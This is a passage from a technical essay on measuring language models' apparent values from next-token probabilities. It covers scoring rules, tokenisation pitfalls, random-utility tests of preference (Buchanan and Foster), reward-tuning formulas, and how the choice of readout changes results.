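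Reliability was worse. When the researchers told the characters that they were at a job interview, the questionnaire's depression levels still agreed with its earlier ones at a kappa of 0.77. GenPT's kappas were between −0.20 and −0.07, which is no better than chance. Wang and colleagues attribute the low values to the small sample. They emphasise that GenPT's results for depression and suicide risk showed no systematic drift towards healthier answers, while the questionnaire's results for suicide risk did. But random results would also show no systematic drift, so its absence counts in GenPT's favour only if GenPT gives roughly the same result when the test is repeated.

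### Stems with "not" in them

Adding "not" to a stem seems like an easy way to check a model's answer. If the model completes "Army rule is ___" with "bad", it should complete "Army rule is not ___" with "good".

Older models often failed such checks. *Negated and Misprimed Probes for Pretrained Language Models* (Kassner and Schütze, 2020) tested BERT and similar models on pairs such as "Birds can ___" and "Birds cannot ___", and found that the models hardly distinguished them. The models supplied words that fit the topic, such as "fly", whether or not the resulting sentence was true.

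In a value probe, this error can make a model look neutral. Suppose a model ignores the "not" and scores 1.10 in favour of "bad" on both the plain stem and the negated one. A researcher who follows the usual practice for reversed survey items flips the sign of the second score and averages the two. The result is zero, the same as for a model with no leaning. Reporting the two scores separately before combining them is therefore safer.

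The finding concerns models from before 2020, and current ones may not share the fault. Christian and colleagues found a reversal between "greatest" and "worst" prompts, which shows sensitivity to an opposite word, though "worst" is an easier cue than "not". Running each stem in both forms takes little effort and tests the model actually in use.

Even a model that handles "not" perfectly may give a misleading answer, because people use negated sentences to correct an assumption, not to name what they value least. The Olympic creed says that "the most important thing in life is not the triumph but the struggle", which makes sense only because many people prize winning. A good predictor of text should therefore continue "The most important thing in life is not" with things that people commonly value, such as money or success. If a model answers "money", that doesn't mean that the model or the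 writers it learned from rank money last.

### A regular answer without a preference

One more stem is a useful warning because it has nothing to do with values. A language model represents each token as a point in a space with many dimensions, and most of that space contains no tokens. A series of experiments on GPT-J, an open base model, inserted points from the empty regions into a request for a definition, and the model defined them anyway. A variant, "A typical definition of '' would be", has nothing between the inner quotation marks. The online post *What's up with all the non-Mormons?* describes the results of extending the experiments to other models.

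One recurring answer was a person who doesn't belong to the Mormon church. The post reports many of the same oddly specific outputs from fifteen more base models in four families, and only speculates about why.

A low temperature, which favours the most likely next word at every step, may be part of the explanation. A definition can plausibly begin with "A person who" and continue with "is not a member of the", after which only a few organisations are likely to follow. If each word in a fifteen-word definition had a probability of 70%, the whole definition would have a probability of only about 0.5%, but at a temperature of zero the program would still print it every time. This doesn't explain why the organisation is so often the Mormon church, but similar training text could lead many models to the same definition.

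Agreement between runs or between models shows that an answer is produced reliably, but the cause can be the sentence frame, the training text or the temperature. Nobody would conclude from the regular answers about who is a Mormon that the sixteen models care about the question. If a stem about the good life had produced one answer as regularly across the four families, however, readers might call that answer a shared value.

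A researcher can test whether the sentence frame is producing the answer by removing the content word from a stem about values. If a model completes "The most important thing in life is" with "love", the researcher should also have it complete "The most important thing in '' is" and the same sentence with an invented word in place of "life". If "love" is the top completion for all three, the word "life" has contributed little to the answer.

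## Scoring the continuations

The researcher now has to turn the next-token distribution into an answer. There are several reasonable ways to do this, and they can give different answers from the same numbers. Suppose a model gives these probabilities after "The most important thing in life is" (the numbers are invented, and twelve tokens hold all the probability):

| Kind of continuation | Probabilities |
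|---|---|
| Openings of longer answers | to 0.16, that 0.08, not 0.06 |
| Value words | happiness 0.14, love 0.12, health 0.09, family 0.08, success 0.07, friends 0.06, children 0.05, money 0.05, relationships 0.04 |

The most likely token is "to", which isn't an answer, since the continuation could be "to be happy" or "to make money". If the researcher ignores such openings, the top answer is "happiness". If the researcher groups words by theme, close relationships come first, because "love", "family", "friends", "children" and "relationships" have a combined probability of 0.35, half of the 0.70 total for value words.

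Some words may be common after almost any stem, so a researcher might also divide each word's probability by its probability after a neutral stem such as "The next word is". If the neutral stem gives happiness a probability of 0.020, love 0.030 and health 0.010, the stem about life makes happiness 7 times as likely, love 4 times and health 9 times. Health then ranks first, assuming the other words score lower.

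For the same output, the model's "top value" can be happiness, close relationships or health, depending on the scoring rule. Someone who chooses the rule after seeing the numbers can therefore determine which of these values is reported as the top one.

### Adding up answers with the same meaning

Adding the probabilities of "Love", "Love." and "loving others" is uncontroversial, because they are arguably different surface forms of one answer. "Love", "friends" and "children" are different answers that share a theme, so whether to add them depends on how broadly the researcher defines the theme. If family and children form one group (0.13), friends and relationships form another (0.10), and love is counted on its own (0.12), happiness is back in first place at 0.14. A broad group has an advantage over a narrow one just because it contains more words. Researchers should therefore fix the groups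 before running the probe and also report the probability of each word.

Even when the groups are fixed, some wordings will be missing from the list. *What Makes the Preferred Thinking Direction for LLMs in Multiple-choice Questions?* (2025) gives an example where the question is "Who barks?" and the options are "dog" and "cat". The model gives "dog" 0.3, "puppy" 0.3 and "cat" 0.4, so "cat" scores highest, although "dog" and "puppy" together have 0.6. Holtzman, West and colleagues (2021) named this problem in *Surface Form Competition*. Different wordings of an answer compete for a fixed amount of probability, so an answer with many common wordings can score lower than an answer with only one.

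Their remedy is the comparison with a neutral text, which they call domain conditional PMI (pointwise mutual information):

score(y) = log [ P(y | x) / P(y | x_domain) ]

Here y is an answer, x is the question, and x_domain is a short text that fits the type of question but omits its content, such as "? the answer is:". An unusual wording like "whirlpool bath" is unlikely after any text, so dividing its probability after x by its probability after x_domain mostly corrects for this.

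Holtzman and colleagues tested this correction on GPT-2 and GPT-3 models of eight sizes, using 16 sets of multiple-choice questions. It had the best or tied-for-best score on 62.5% to 86.7% of the sets, depending on the model's size. For the largest GPT-3, it raised accuracy on one set of school science questions from 33.2% to 58.0%. But it lowered accuracy on some sets, including HellaSwag, where the model has to pick the most plausible continuation of a passage. The same model's accuracy there fell from 57.6% to 53.5%.

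It is less clear that competition between wordings explains the gains. Holtzman and colleagues tested this by reversing a set of questions about cause and effect. In the original version, the model scored "it was 3am" and "it was crowded" as endings for "The bar closed because". In the reversed version, it scored a single ending, "the bar closed", after each of the two causes, so there were no competing endings. Plain probability did only 0.7 percentage points better on the reversed questions than on the originals, averaged over the eight models, while the correction had gained 2.9 points on the originals. The reversed questions were probably less natural, which may have lowered the scores. Still, much of the correction's benefit may come from something else, such as cancelling the advantage of common phrases.

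A value probe has no answer key to show whether the researcher chose a good neutral stem. In the example, health leads because its neutral probability is 0.010. If that figure were 0.015, its ratio would be 6 and happiness would lead. Ratios for rare words are especially sensitive to small differences in probability. A word that rises from 0.0001 to 0.001 has a ratio of 10 and would rank above health, even though the model would produce it only about once in a thousand samples.

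A neutral stem can also remove part of what the researcher wants to measure. If the comparison stem is "A good thing is", any tendency of the model to treat love as good will raise the probability of "love" there too, and lower its corrected score. The corrected score is best read as measuring only how much more likely the phrase about life makes a word than the comparison stem does. Whatever the corrected scores, the model in the example would still write "happiness" more often than "health".

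### When competition cannot change the winner

Wiegreffe, Finlayson and colleagues (2023), in *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy*, give a condition under which a researcher can ignore competition from unlisted wordings. Let M be the total probability on the listed answers. Competition can't change the winner if

1 − M < P(first) − P(second)

Suppose a model assigns a probability of 0.55 to "whirlpool bath" and 0.35 to "puddle", which leaves 0.10 for all other continuations. Even if those were all other words for a puddle, the combined probability for "puddle" and its synonyms would be only 0.45, still less than 0.55.

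The invented distribution fails this test because happiness leads love by only 0.02, while 0.30 of the probability lies outside the value words. If the probability on "to" includes 0.05 for "to love and be loved" and 0.02 for "to be happy", love moves ahead, 0.17 to 0.16. If the value words kept the same relative probabilities, they would need to hold more than 97% of the total, rather than 70%, to guarantee happiness's lead.

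Close relationships leads happiness by 0.21 (0.35 minus 0.14), which also fails the test because it is less than the remaining 0.30. Relationships may still be the correct winner. To catch up, happiness would need at least 0.21 of that 0.30 even if relationships got none of it, which seems unlikely because "to" can easily lead to "to love". The researcher can check by running the model again with "to", "that" and "not" added to the stem in turn, and sorting the longer answers into the same groups.

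Another approach is to raise M by listing the permitted answers in the prompt. Wiegreffe and colleagues tried this on three sets of multiple-choice questions with six models, all now several years old. For OPT 30B, a base model from Meta, the condition held for fewer than 1% of questions when the prompt contained only the question, the format closest to a completion probe. When they listed the options with letters and added one worked example, it held for 55% to 78%, depending on the set.

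However, more probability on the options did not always mean better answers. Across prompts, the two were strongly correlated for the two strongest models, both of which had training beyond text prediction (rank correlations of 0.86 to 1.00). For OPT 30B and a smaller GPT-3 base model, the correlations were negative on all three sets, from −0.42 to −0.91. Listing the options made these base models give them more probability but did not help the models choose the right one.

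A high M in a value probe is therefore evidence that the model has understood the format, but not that the ranking of the answers is meaningful. Listing the options also turns the probe into a multiple-choice question, which introduces position bias. The prior correction consistently helped when the prompt left the options out, but usually hurt the two strongest models overall. It has therefore worked most reliably when a base model continues a bare stem, although it was tested on questions with right answers.

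### Answers of several tokens

To compare "to be happy" with "happiness", the researcher multiplies the probabilities of the tokens in "to be happy". If "to" has a probability of 0.16, "be" has 0.40 after "to", and "happy" has 0.30 after "to be", the phrase has a probability of 0.16 × 0.40 × 0.30, or about 0.019. The model therefore produces "happiness" about seven times as often as "to be happy".

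Every extra token lowers the product, so longer answers tend to lose. Researchers often compensate by dividing the logarithm of the probability by the answer's length, in tokens or in characters:

- Raw score: L = Σ_j log P(token j | stem and earlier tokens)
- Score per token: L / number of tokens
- Score per character: L / number of characters

"Happiness" is a single token, so it scores −1.97 both raw and per token. "To be happy" scores −3.95 raw but −1.32 per token, so the per-token average ranks it above "happiness". Its average is high because "be" and "happy" are easy to predict after "to". *Consistency Without Alignment* (Huynh, 2026), a small study by an independent researcher, rejects the per-token average as the main score because averaging replaces a bias towards short options with a bias towards predictable ones.

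Dividing by the number of characters creates a different distortion, which favors long words. Among the nine value words, "happiness" stays first, at −0.22 per character, but "relationships", the least likely of the nine, rises to second, at −0.25, because it has 13 letters. "Love" falls from second to eighth because it has only four.

Length normalisation can still help when choosing between long answers. On HellaSwag, scoring by the per-token average raised the largest GPT-3's accuracy from 57.6% to 77.2%. Holtzman and colleagues suggest two possible reasons. Models may put a little too much probability on irrelevant tokens at every step, which penalises long answers. An answer's length may also roughly track how unlikely it is in general, so dividing by length works somewhat like the prior correction.

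The choice of rule makes a large difference. Huynh had seven small models choose clues in a task based on a board game, with options such as "moves" (one token) and "stays still" (three tokens). Huynh scored every choice by the raw sum, the per-token average and a prior correction, and reports that the rules agreed on the chosen option only 58.0% and 63.4% of the time. Huynh chose the prior correction as the main rule in advance and reports the findings under all three, which is a good example for value probes to follow.

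*How to Evaluate When You Don't Know How to Evaluate?* (Qian, Samuel and colleagues, 2026) compared ways of testing 26 small base models on 80 tasks in four languages. The criteria were whether scores rose steadily during training, differed clearly from chance and ranked the models consistently. Dividing by the number of characters did best overall, but won only 55% of its comparisons. Of the three methods, the prior correction was best at separating the small models from chance, but its scores rose least steadily during training. Its advantage in separating models from chance disappeared in three larger models.

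In one case, two test designs ranked six Norwegian models in largely opposite orders. The designs differed in five respects, including the normalisation and whether the prompt listed the options, so the reversal can't be attributed to the scoring rule alone. A method that tracks training well may still not measure values well.

If a claim is about how often a model gives an answer, I expect the raw probability of the whole answer to be the right measure, because it directly estimates that frequency at a temperature of 1. A normalised score ranks answers by a different standard, so the researcher has to explain why that standard suits the claim.

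### Where a word begins and ends

Most current tokenisers attach a space to the front of a word, so "love" with a leading space and "love" without one are different tokens. After a stem that ends in "is", the model puts nearly all of its probability for the word on the version with the space. A researcher who looks up only the version without the space will conclude that the model hardly ever says "love". *Mind the Gap* (2025) reports that this choice of token alone changed accuracy in multiple-choice tests by as much as 11%.

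One remedy is to add up the probabilities of each option's versions, as *Language-model ratings of depression reflect the rater more than the patient* (2026) does for ratings on a scale. The option with the highest total may not be the one the model would write at a temperature of zero. For example, an option with two versions at 0.25 each beats an option with a single version at 0.40, but the version at 0.40 is still the most likely next token. Capitalization creates the same problem, so the researcher should decide in advance whether "Love" and "love" count as one answer.

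A leading space marks where a word starts, but not where it ends. Suppose a tokeniser splits "friendship" into "friends" and "hip". The 0.06 for "friends" then includes every case in which the model goes on to write "friendship". Pimentel and Meister (2024), in *How to Compute the Probability of a Word*, derive the correction:

P(word) = P(its tokens) × P(a new word starts next) / P(a new word starts here)

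A word can also end because the text ends, and a value probe should count a full stop as the end of a word too. After a complete stem, the last term is usually close to one. But if "hip" follows "friends" 20% of the time, "friends" gets 0.06 × 0.8, or 0.048, and "friendship" gets 0.012.

Without the correction, the researcher would count that 0.012 under both words. *Leading Whitespaces of Language Models' Subword Vocabulary Pose a Confound* (Oh and Schuler, 2024) proves that this double counting can make the probabilities of all words add up to more than one. In the extreme case, a model is certain to write "mat" and then certain to add "ron", so "mat" and "matron" both appear to have a probability of one. The effect is often small. When Pimentel and Meister corrected two earlier analyses of reading times and word lengths, the measurements changed but the conclusions did not.

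Even a complete word may be only part of the model's answer. "Health" can be the start of "health insurance", and "love" the start of "love of money". Only longer continuations can show how often this happens, so it is worth sampling a few hundred and reading some of them.

### What the top answer leaves out

Reporting only the top answer hides how close the others were. In the example, "happiness" has 20% of the probability on value words, so four out of five one-word answers would name something else. The entropy of the rescaled probabilities, H = −Σ p log₂ p, summarises the spread and is 3.05 bits here. Raising 2 to that power gives 8.3, so the distribution over the nine words is about as spread out as an even split between eight.

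A large shift in probability may not change the top answer, though a tiny one can reverse a near-tie. If all 0.08 of the probability on "that" moved to "money", "money" would rise from 0.05 to 0.13, but "happiness" would still be the top value word.

Qian and colleagues found a similar loss of information in ordinary tests. Accuracy depends only on which option the model rates most probable, so it doesn't improve as the right answer gains probability until that answer overtakes the rest. Among the small models, the probability of the right answer was more informative than the alternative measures in 93% of comparisons. Among the larger models the figure fell to 63%, since accuracy becomes more useful once a model is well above chance.

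### The minimum to report

Besides the exact prompt and the model version, a reader needs at least the following to judge a result:

- whether the stem ends in a space, and whether the researcher used a chat template
- the accepted answers and groups, and whether the researcher fixed them before the run
- how the score treats spaces, capital letters and answers of several tokens
- the probability of each accepted answer, their total, and the most likely continuations outside the list
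- the raw probabilities next to any corrected scores, with the neutral stem or length rule behind the correction

In the invented distribution, "happiness" was the most likely value word, with a probability of 0.14, just ahead of "love" at 0.12, but five words for close relationships had a total probability of 0.35. The openings of longer answers had another 0.30, which is enough to change the ranking of single words or of groups.

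## Reading probabilities as strengths of preference

A reader might conclude that the model values happiness slightly more than love, since "happiness" was only slightly more probable in the invented distribution. Economists have a theory in which choice probabilities measure strength of preference, and its central formula is the softmax.

### Choosing a token as a noisy choice

In a random utility model, a chooser attaches a value, called a utility, to each option. With each choice, random noise shifts each utility up or down, and the chooser takes whichever option comes out highest. A commuter who likes the train a little more than the car will take the train on most days and drive on others. The proportion of train days shows how much more the commuter likes the train, relative to the size of the noise.

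Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, prove that sampling a token by softmax is equivalent to a choice of this kind:

U_i = u_i + τ · ε_i

Here u_i is the logit of token i, τ is the temperature and ε_i is noise, drawn separately for each token from a Gumbel distribution. The chance that a Gumbel draw falls below x is exp(−exp(−x)).

For token i to win, the noise on every other token j has to fall below (u_i − u_j)/τ + ε_i. The proof holds ε_i fixed, multiplies these chances together and then averages over all values of ε_i. Substituting t = exp(−ε_i) reduces the average to a simple integral:

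P(i) = ∫₀^∞ exp(−K·t) dt = 1/K, where K = Σ_j exp((u_j − u_i)/τ)

The result, 1/K, is the softmax probability of token i. Temperature only sets the size of the noise. At temperature zero there is no noise, so the choices show which option ranks first but not by how much.

Economists can't observe people's utilities directly, so they estimate them from many choices. Researchers can read the logits of an open-weight model (one whose developer has published its parameters) directly, which makes treating those logits as utilities attractive.

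### Why the equivalence is not evidence of a preference

The proof uses nothing about language models except the softmax, so it applies to any program that ends in one. A program that sorts photographs into cats and dogs also picks the highest of several noisy "utilities", but nobody thinks it wants to see cats. When a language model completes "The capital of France is", the word with the highest utility in this sense is "Paris".

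*Multinomial logit processes and preference discovery* (Cerreia-Vioglio, Maccheroni and colleagues, 2020) restates a theorem by the psychologist Duncan Luce. Each option has one fixed number that gives the right softmax probabilities on every menu if and only if every option has some chance of being chosen and the odds between any two options stay the same whatever else is on offer. A language model computes new logits for every prompt, so the probabilities from one prompt will always fit a softmax. We therefore need to check whether the same numbers still work when the menu changes.

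Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues also study a chooser whose scores have two parts:

score(a) = u(a)/λ + α(a)

Here u(a) is how much the chooser values option a, λ is the noise, and α(a) is a bias that exists before any deliberation. In their example, a person picks one of several QR codes and receives a euro for each black square in it. With no time to count the squares, the person picks by appearance and prior information. These picks still follow a softmax, but they depend only on α, so they can't be used to infer how much the person likes money.

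An observer who sees choices from only one menu under one set of conditions can recover only the sum of the two parts. A single completion stem has the same limitation, since the logit of "love" could come entirely from how common the phrase is.

### Six tests of whether the scores behave like utilities

Buchanan and Foster therefore tested whether models' scores stay consistent from one menu to another. They asked twelve models to choose between investment portfolios labelled A and B, each described by its expected return (2% to 18%) and its standard deviation (10% to 55%), a measure of risk. The prompt ended with "I choose Option", and they counted the next token as the model's choice. Seven models were open-weight, from the Gemma, Llama, Ministral and Qwen families. The other five were proprietary, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and for these they mostly had to estimate the probabilities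 from repeated samples. All twelve answered without reasoning first, and some, such as GPT-4o, date from 2024.

| Test | What the model has to do | Scores of the twelve models |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | Put all its probability on the labels offered | 0.758 to 1.000 |
| Reflexivity | Give two labels for the same portfolio equal probability | 0.000 to 0.836 |
| Monotonicity | Favour a portfolio with a higher return and a lower risk | 1.000 for all |
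| Transitivity | Choose a over c, if it chooses a over b and b over c | 0.857 to 1.000 |
| Continuity | Reach a point of indifference as a worse portfolio gradually turns into a better one | 1.000 for all |
| Independence of irrelevant alternatives | Keep the odds between two portfolios unchanged when a clearly worse third one joins them | 0.122 to 0.920 |

Completeness is the total probability on the permitted answers, which the previous section called M. For monotonicity, transitivity and continuity, the score is the share of cases that the model passes. The other two have their own formulas:

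- Reflexivity = 1 − |P(A) − P(B)| / (P(A) + P(B))
- Independence = 2 / (1 + exp|D|), where D is the change in the log-odds between the two original portfolios

If options A and B are the same portfolio and a model gives A a probability of 75% and B 25%, its reflexivity score is 0.5. If adding a third portfolio triples the odds of the model choosing the first over the second, its independence score is also 0.5.

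The perfect scores on monotonicity show that the models read the menus and react sensibly to them. Transitivity scores are also far above the 0.5 that random answers would give. But a model could easily pass both tests without weighing one good against another. A program that always took the higher return would pass both, and a program that always chose the alphabetically first word would be perfectly transitive.

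The continuity result is weaker than its name suggests. Buchanan and Foster compare a reference portfolio with several points on a path from a worse portfolio to a better one. A model passes if it rejects at least one point and accepts at least one other, so a model that jumped from near-certain rejection to near-certain acceptance would also pass.

Most of the models fail reflexivity. Nine of the twelve score below 0.1, so they put more than 95% of their probability on one label, on average, when the two portfolios are identical. Buchanan and Foster argue that this does no economic harm, because either label leads to the same portfolio, but their appendix shows that the problem also affects choices between different portfolios. For the seven open-weight models, they checked how often a model chose the same position after the two portfolios had swapped places. This never happened in 1,260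 comparisons where one portfolio had both a higher return and a lower risk. It happened in 14% of comparisons where the higher return came with a higher risk, and in 42% where the two portfolios had equal utility by the fitted formula. Questions about values resemble these harder cases more than the easy ones, since few people would say that love is better than health in every respect.

### When a third option changes the odds

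Gemma 4 has the lowest independence score, at 0.122. That score would mean that adding a portfolio worse than both originals shifts the odds between them by a factor of about 15, if the change were the same on every menu.

*Does a Hosted Decision Model Respect Irrelevant Alternatives?* (2026) points out that people also violate independence. Suppose a commuter is equally likely to drive or take a red bus, and the company adds an identical blue bus. Independence keeps the odds of driving against taking the red bus at 1:1, so the probability of driving falls to a third. More plausibly, the commuter still drives half the time and splits the rest between the buses, which raises those odds to 2:1. In a value probe, "family" and "relatives" could split probability in the same way.

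A chooser that fails the test can therefore still have preferences, but no fixed number can represent an option on every menu, which is a problem for anyone who wants to report one. *Measuring the Machine* (2026) illustrates this with a survey question about how important family is. With all the options listed, a model might give "very important" 84% and "not very important" 7%. If the researcher removes "not at all important", which the model had hardly ever chosen, the figures might become 75% and 15%. The ratio between the two answers would then fall from 12:1 to 5:1.

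Buchanan and Foster notice that models with severe position bias also tend to do badly on independence, and suggest that both come from sensitivity to position. Part of the link may simply come from logit scale. Both indices depend on the size of the logit gaps, so a model with larger logits scores worse for the same proportional error. Llama 3.1 8B has the smallest logits of the twelve models and the best scores on both tests, while Gemma 4 has the largest logits and is at or near the bottom on both. When Buchanan and Foster trained three otherwise identical models to have logit scales of 1, 2 and 4, independence fell from 0.948 to 0.857 and then to 0.496. Scale can't fully explain that drop, though, because the shift in log-odds implied by these scores grew about tenfold while the scale grew fourfold.

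### Separating a preference from a position

A researcher can correct for position by asking each question twice, once with the options in each order. Suppose a model chooses an option with a probability of 0.88 when it comes first and 0.27 when it comes second. The first result looks like a strong preference for the option, and the second like a preference against it.

The log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), are 1.99 for the first order and −0.99 for the second. If coming first adds a fixed amount to the log-odds and coming second subtracts the same amount, then:

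- preference + position = 1.99
- preference − position = −0.99

Adding the equations and halving gives a preference of 0.50, and subtracting them gives a position effect of 1.49. A preference of 0.50 corresponds to a probability of 62%, so the model slightly prefers the option. The position effect is about three times as large, enough on its own to make a model choose the first of two equally good options 82% of the time.

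Averaging the two probabilities directly would give 57.5%. Averaging the log-odds is better if position has an additive effect on the logits, because that effect then cancels exactly. Buchanan and Foster use this correction in all their tests except completeness and reflexivity, averaging over all six orders when there are three options.

The correction assumes that position has the same effect in both orders of a given pair, but it allows the effect to differ between pairs. Buchanan and Foster's results show why assuming the same effect for every pair would be unsafe. For Qwen 3 8B, the average advantage of the first option was 0.30 on one set of menus and −0.97 on another, so a researcher who estimated it on the first set and subtracted it on the second would have made the bias worse. The method can't give a finite estimate when a sampled model gives the same answer every time, because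 twenty choices out of twenty correspond to infinite log-odds. The researcher can then say only that the true figure is probably large.

### Twelve estimates of risk aversion

With the corrected scores, Buchanan and Foster estimated how each model trades return against risk. They assumed that a portfolio's utility is

V = μ − ρ · R, where R = σ² + μ²

and that the logit gap is κ times the difference in V. Here μ is the expected return, σ is the standard deviation and ρ measures risk aversion (they write it as β). The scale κ shows how strongly a difference in utility affects the model's probabilities.

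All twelve estimates of ρ were positive, from 0.0031 for Qwen 3 8B to 0.0114 for Ministral 3 8B. For example, one portfolio might return 10% with a standard deviation of 20%, and another 16% with a standard deviation of 40%. Their values of R are 500 and 1,856. The riskier portfolio returns 6 points more, but its R is 1,356 higher, so it is preferred if ρ is below 6/1,356, or 0.0044. By this formula, Qwen would choose the riskier portfolio and Ministral the safer one.

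The values of κ differed far more, from 0.039 for Llama 3.1 8B to 1.482 for Gemma 4. Suppose that, for both models, one portfolio is better than another by 5 units of V. Gemma 4 would choose it 99.9% of the time and Llama only 55%, even though the two models could have exactly the same trade-off between return and risk. We therefore can't conclude from a higher probability that one model holds a value more strongly than another.

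With only two parameters, the formula explained 89% to 98% of the variation in the open-weight models' corrected scores on menus that Buchanan and Foster had chosen to make the estimates precise. On randomly drawn menus, it explained only 48% to 71%, although the estimates of ρ hardly changed.

Changing the wording moved the estimates of ρ much more for some models. When the prompt presented the same portfolios in a compact list, Ministral's ρ dropped from 0.0114 to 0.0043, just low enough for the formula to predict that it chooses the riskier portfolio in the example. Llama 3.1 8B's fell from 0.0091 to 0.0002, a change larger than the full range across the twelve models. With a standard error of 0.0001, the new estimate is hard to distinguish from zero. Gemma 4's stayed between 0.0044 and 0.0050 in all three wordings. Whether a model appears risk averse, or more risk averse than another,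 can therefore depend on the layout of the question, and testing is needed to find out which models are stable.

Letting models reason before they answered did not remove the problem either. When Buchanan and Foster tried this with four open-weight models, the position effect grew in all four, and for Qwen 3 8B it also changed direction. Estimated risk aversion fell by over 40% in two models and rose by about a quarter in the other two.

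### Installing a preference to check the measurement

Buchanan and Foster then trained Llama 3.1 8B towards two known levels of risk aversion, 0.0001 and 0.0045, and measured its risk aversion again on menus that were not in the training data. The estimates were 0.000087 and 0.00456. They report that both targets lie within the 95% confidence intervals, but based on the standard errors they give, 0.000003 and 0.000017, both fall just outside. The estimates are still only 13% and 1% off, so the method can recover a preference of this kind when there is one.

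An earlier version of this training taught the models the target utility but did not yet penalize them for changing the odds when a third option appeared. The estimates of ρ also matched the targets closely, but the two models scored only 0.355 and 0.587 on independence, compared with 0.920 for Llama before this training. So a model with a known, well-defined preference can score much worse on the test than a model with only a faint one. This is another reason a low independence score doesn't prove that there is no preference to measure.

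The new menus used the same wording as the training menus, so the result doesn't show that the preference would appear in another format. *Can Language Representation Models Think in Bets?* (Tang and Kejriwal, 2022) gives some reason for caution. It reports that the performance of older, BERT-type models trained to choose sensible bets fell by more than 25% on average when the structure of the question changed, though it remained well above chance.

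### From labelled options to an open stem

The portfolio experiment resembles a completion probe because the model continues a fixed sentence with one token. But that token is a label, "A" or "B", and a researcher can swap the labels so that any advantage of "A" helps each portfolio once and cancels out. In "The most important thing in life is", the word "happiness" is both the label and the option, so no swap can remove the advantage it gets from being a common word. The nearest substitute is to divide the word's probability by its probability after a neutral stem, but the result depends on the neutral stem.

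Most of the six tests also lose their meaning on a single open stem:

- Completeness needs a list of permitted answers, which the researcher has to supply.
- Reflexivity would require equal probabilities for "children" and "kids", although one wording can be more common for reasons unrelated to values.
- Monotonicity needs an answer that is better in every respect. Anyone who wants money would rather have plenty of it, but "money" is still a likelier continuation than "plenty of money".
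- Continuity needs options that change by degrees, and there is no series of steps from "love" to "health".
- Transitivity and independence hold automatically within one distribution. Any list of probabilities has a consistent order, and dropping a word from the list and rescaling leaves the other ratios unchanged.

So these tests either can't be applied to an open stem or are satisfied by arithmetic alone. To learn whether the stem's scores behave like utilities, a researcher needs separate prompts that offer explicit options, and can then fit utilities to many pairwise choices. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) recommends treating such tests as diagnostics of a trained system rather than evidence of a stable utility function, because the results vary with the prompt, the model, its version and the subject. Buchanan and Foster restrict their claims to single-token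 choices between portfolios.

### What reward training adds to the base probabilities

A second link between probabilities and preferences comes from training. It explains the formula that Christian and colleagues use for a model tuned on a reward. Such training tries to raise the average reward of the model's answers while keeping the model close to its base version. For a single prompt, the tuned probabilities π(y) maximise

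Σ_y π(y) · r(y) − (1/β) · Σ_y π(y) · ln[π(y) / π_base(y)]

The first sum is the average reward. The second, called the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the model has moved from its base version, and a larger β makes moving cheaper. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) gives a short derivation of the solution. Take the derivative with respect to π(y), add a constant λ to keep the probabilities adding up to one, and set the result to zero:

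r(y) − (1/β) · (ln[π(y) / π_base(y)] + 1) + λ = 0

Rearranging gives

ln π(y) = ln π_base(y) + β · r(y) + constant

and taking exponentials gives probabilities proportional to π_base(y) · exp(β · r(y)). The logit of a tuned model thus has two parts, like the scores of the person choosing a QR code. One part was there before the reward had any effect, and the other reflects what the reward favours.

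The top answer may not reflect the second part. Suppose a base model gives "happiness" 0.20 and "honesty" 0.02 after the stem about life, and training adds a scaled reward β · r of 1.5 to "honesty" and nothing to any other answer. The weight of "honesty" becomes 0.02 × e^1.5, or about 0.09. Dividing by the new total weight of 1.07 gives final probabilities of 0.19 for "happiness" and 0.08 for "honesty". "Happiness" is still the top answer, even though training favoured only "honesty".

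Comparing the model with its base version would show that "honesty" has become about four times as likely and "happiness" slightly less likely. Researchers compare real models in a similar way, using the logarithms of such probability ratios.

High probabilities can mislead too. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2024) shows that the tuned model inherits the base model's leanings even when the reward represents people's preferences perfectly. Suppose 70% of people prefer apples to oranges. In the standard model of such comparisons, the reward for apples is then higher by ln(70/30), or 0.85. If the base model already favours apples by 80 to 20 and β, which multiplies the reward, is 1, the odds become 4 × 2.33, or 9.3 to one, and the tuned model says "apples" 90% of the time. With a β of 5, even a base model with no leaning would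 say it 98.6% of the time after tuning. Both figures are well above the 70% of people who prefer apples, and the second is so high mainly because the developer chose a large β.

The formula describes an ideal end point. Actual training goes through several stages and may stop before reaching it. The reward also usually applies to a whole reply, so the probability of a first token such as "honesty" rises or falls according to all the replies that could start with it. Separating the two parts also requires the base model's probabilities, which developers of proprietary models rarely provide.

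## Repeating the probe with another readout, wording and order

Changing the layout of the question was enough to change some models' estimated risk aversion in Buchanan and Foster's experiment. The readout can matter just as much. Researchers commonly use four:

- **Token probability:** look up the probability of each option's label, such as "A", as the next token.
- **Whole-answer probability:** score a complete answer, such as "A. Very important", usually per token.
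- **Sampled text:** let the model write replies, and have a person or a classifier decide which option each reply expresses.
- **Direct question:** ask the model which word is likeliest or best, rather than measuring the word's probability.

### One question, three results

Suppose a survey asks how important family is, with the options "A. Very important", "B. Rather important", "C. Not very important" and "D. Not at all important". Suppose also that a model's next-token probabilities are 0.12 for "A", 0.18 for "B", 0.03 for "C", 0.01 for "D" and 0.66 for the word "As".

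By token probability, the answer is B, "rather important".

To score whole answers, the researcher also needs the probabilities of the later tokens. After "A", the model usually copies the rest of the option correctly, with probabilities of 0.90 for the full stop, 0.95 for "Very" and 0.99 for "important". After "B", it often writes "Very" instead of "Rather", which gets only 0.40. The geometric mean of the token probabilities is 0.56 for A and 0.50 for B. C and D score lower, so the answer is now A, "very important".

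If the researcher samples text instead, the most common result is a refusal. About two-thirds of the replies begin with "As", and most of those explain that an AI has no family.

All three measurements are correct, but they describe different things: the likeliest label, the best-scoring complete answer, and what a user would usually see.

### Asking about a word instead of measuring it

In *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models*, Hu and Levy (2023) compared asking models direct questions with measuring their probabilities. They used three small Flan-T5 models and three GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 models, all now outdated. In the simplest task, they measured the probability of "wings" after "A butterfly is a flying insect with four large", then asked the models in three ways which word should come next. If a model's answers perfectly reflected its own predictions,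 it would give "wings" the same probability each time.

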